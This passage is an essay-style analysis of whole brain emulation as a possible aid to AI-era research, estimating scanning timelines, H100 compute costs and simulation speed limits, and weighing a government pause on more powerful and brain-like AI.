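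Powerful AI could speed up emulation, but researchers would still have to do the laboratory work. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Researchers would then have to scan, copy and test at least one mouse, which might take two to four months. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take about as long again. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time, but more than a year seems more likely. It would probably take much longer if researchers wanted to know how a copy changes over time.

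The first copies would also be expensive and fairly slow. Each would need, by rough estimates, 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors, the kind AI companies use, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At $2 an hour per processor, a copy would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The processors would have to exchange signals after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which would probably limit the copy to about five times human speed. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a millionth of a second, about as long as a single message takes to travel between processors.

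Suppose Byrnes is right that emulations would have at most two years before other people built brain-like AI. At five times human speed, a copied researcher could do ten years of work in that time. Running the copy at $40,000 an hour would cost about $700 million, or $8,000 for each hour of human thought. A living researcher would be far cheaper, and so would an AI system if people could trust it with the work. Nobody could afford to run thousands of copies for centuries of subjective time at these prices, although better hardware and simpler brain models could lower the cost.

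Emulation could still matter if governments paused the development of more powerful AI until the scanning, the mouse tests and a long trial of the first human copy were finished. Human copies might then help decide when and how to resume development. The pause would also have to cover brain-like AI, which emulation research might make easier to build.
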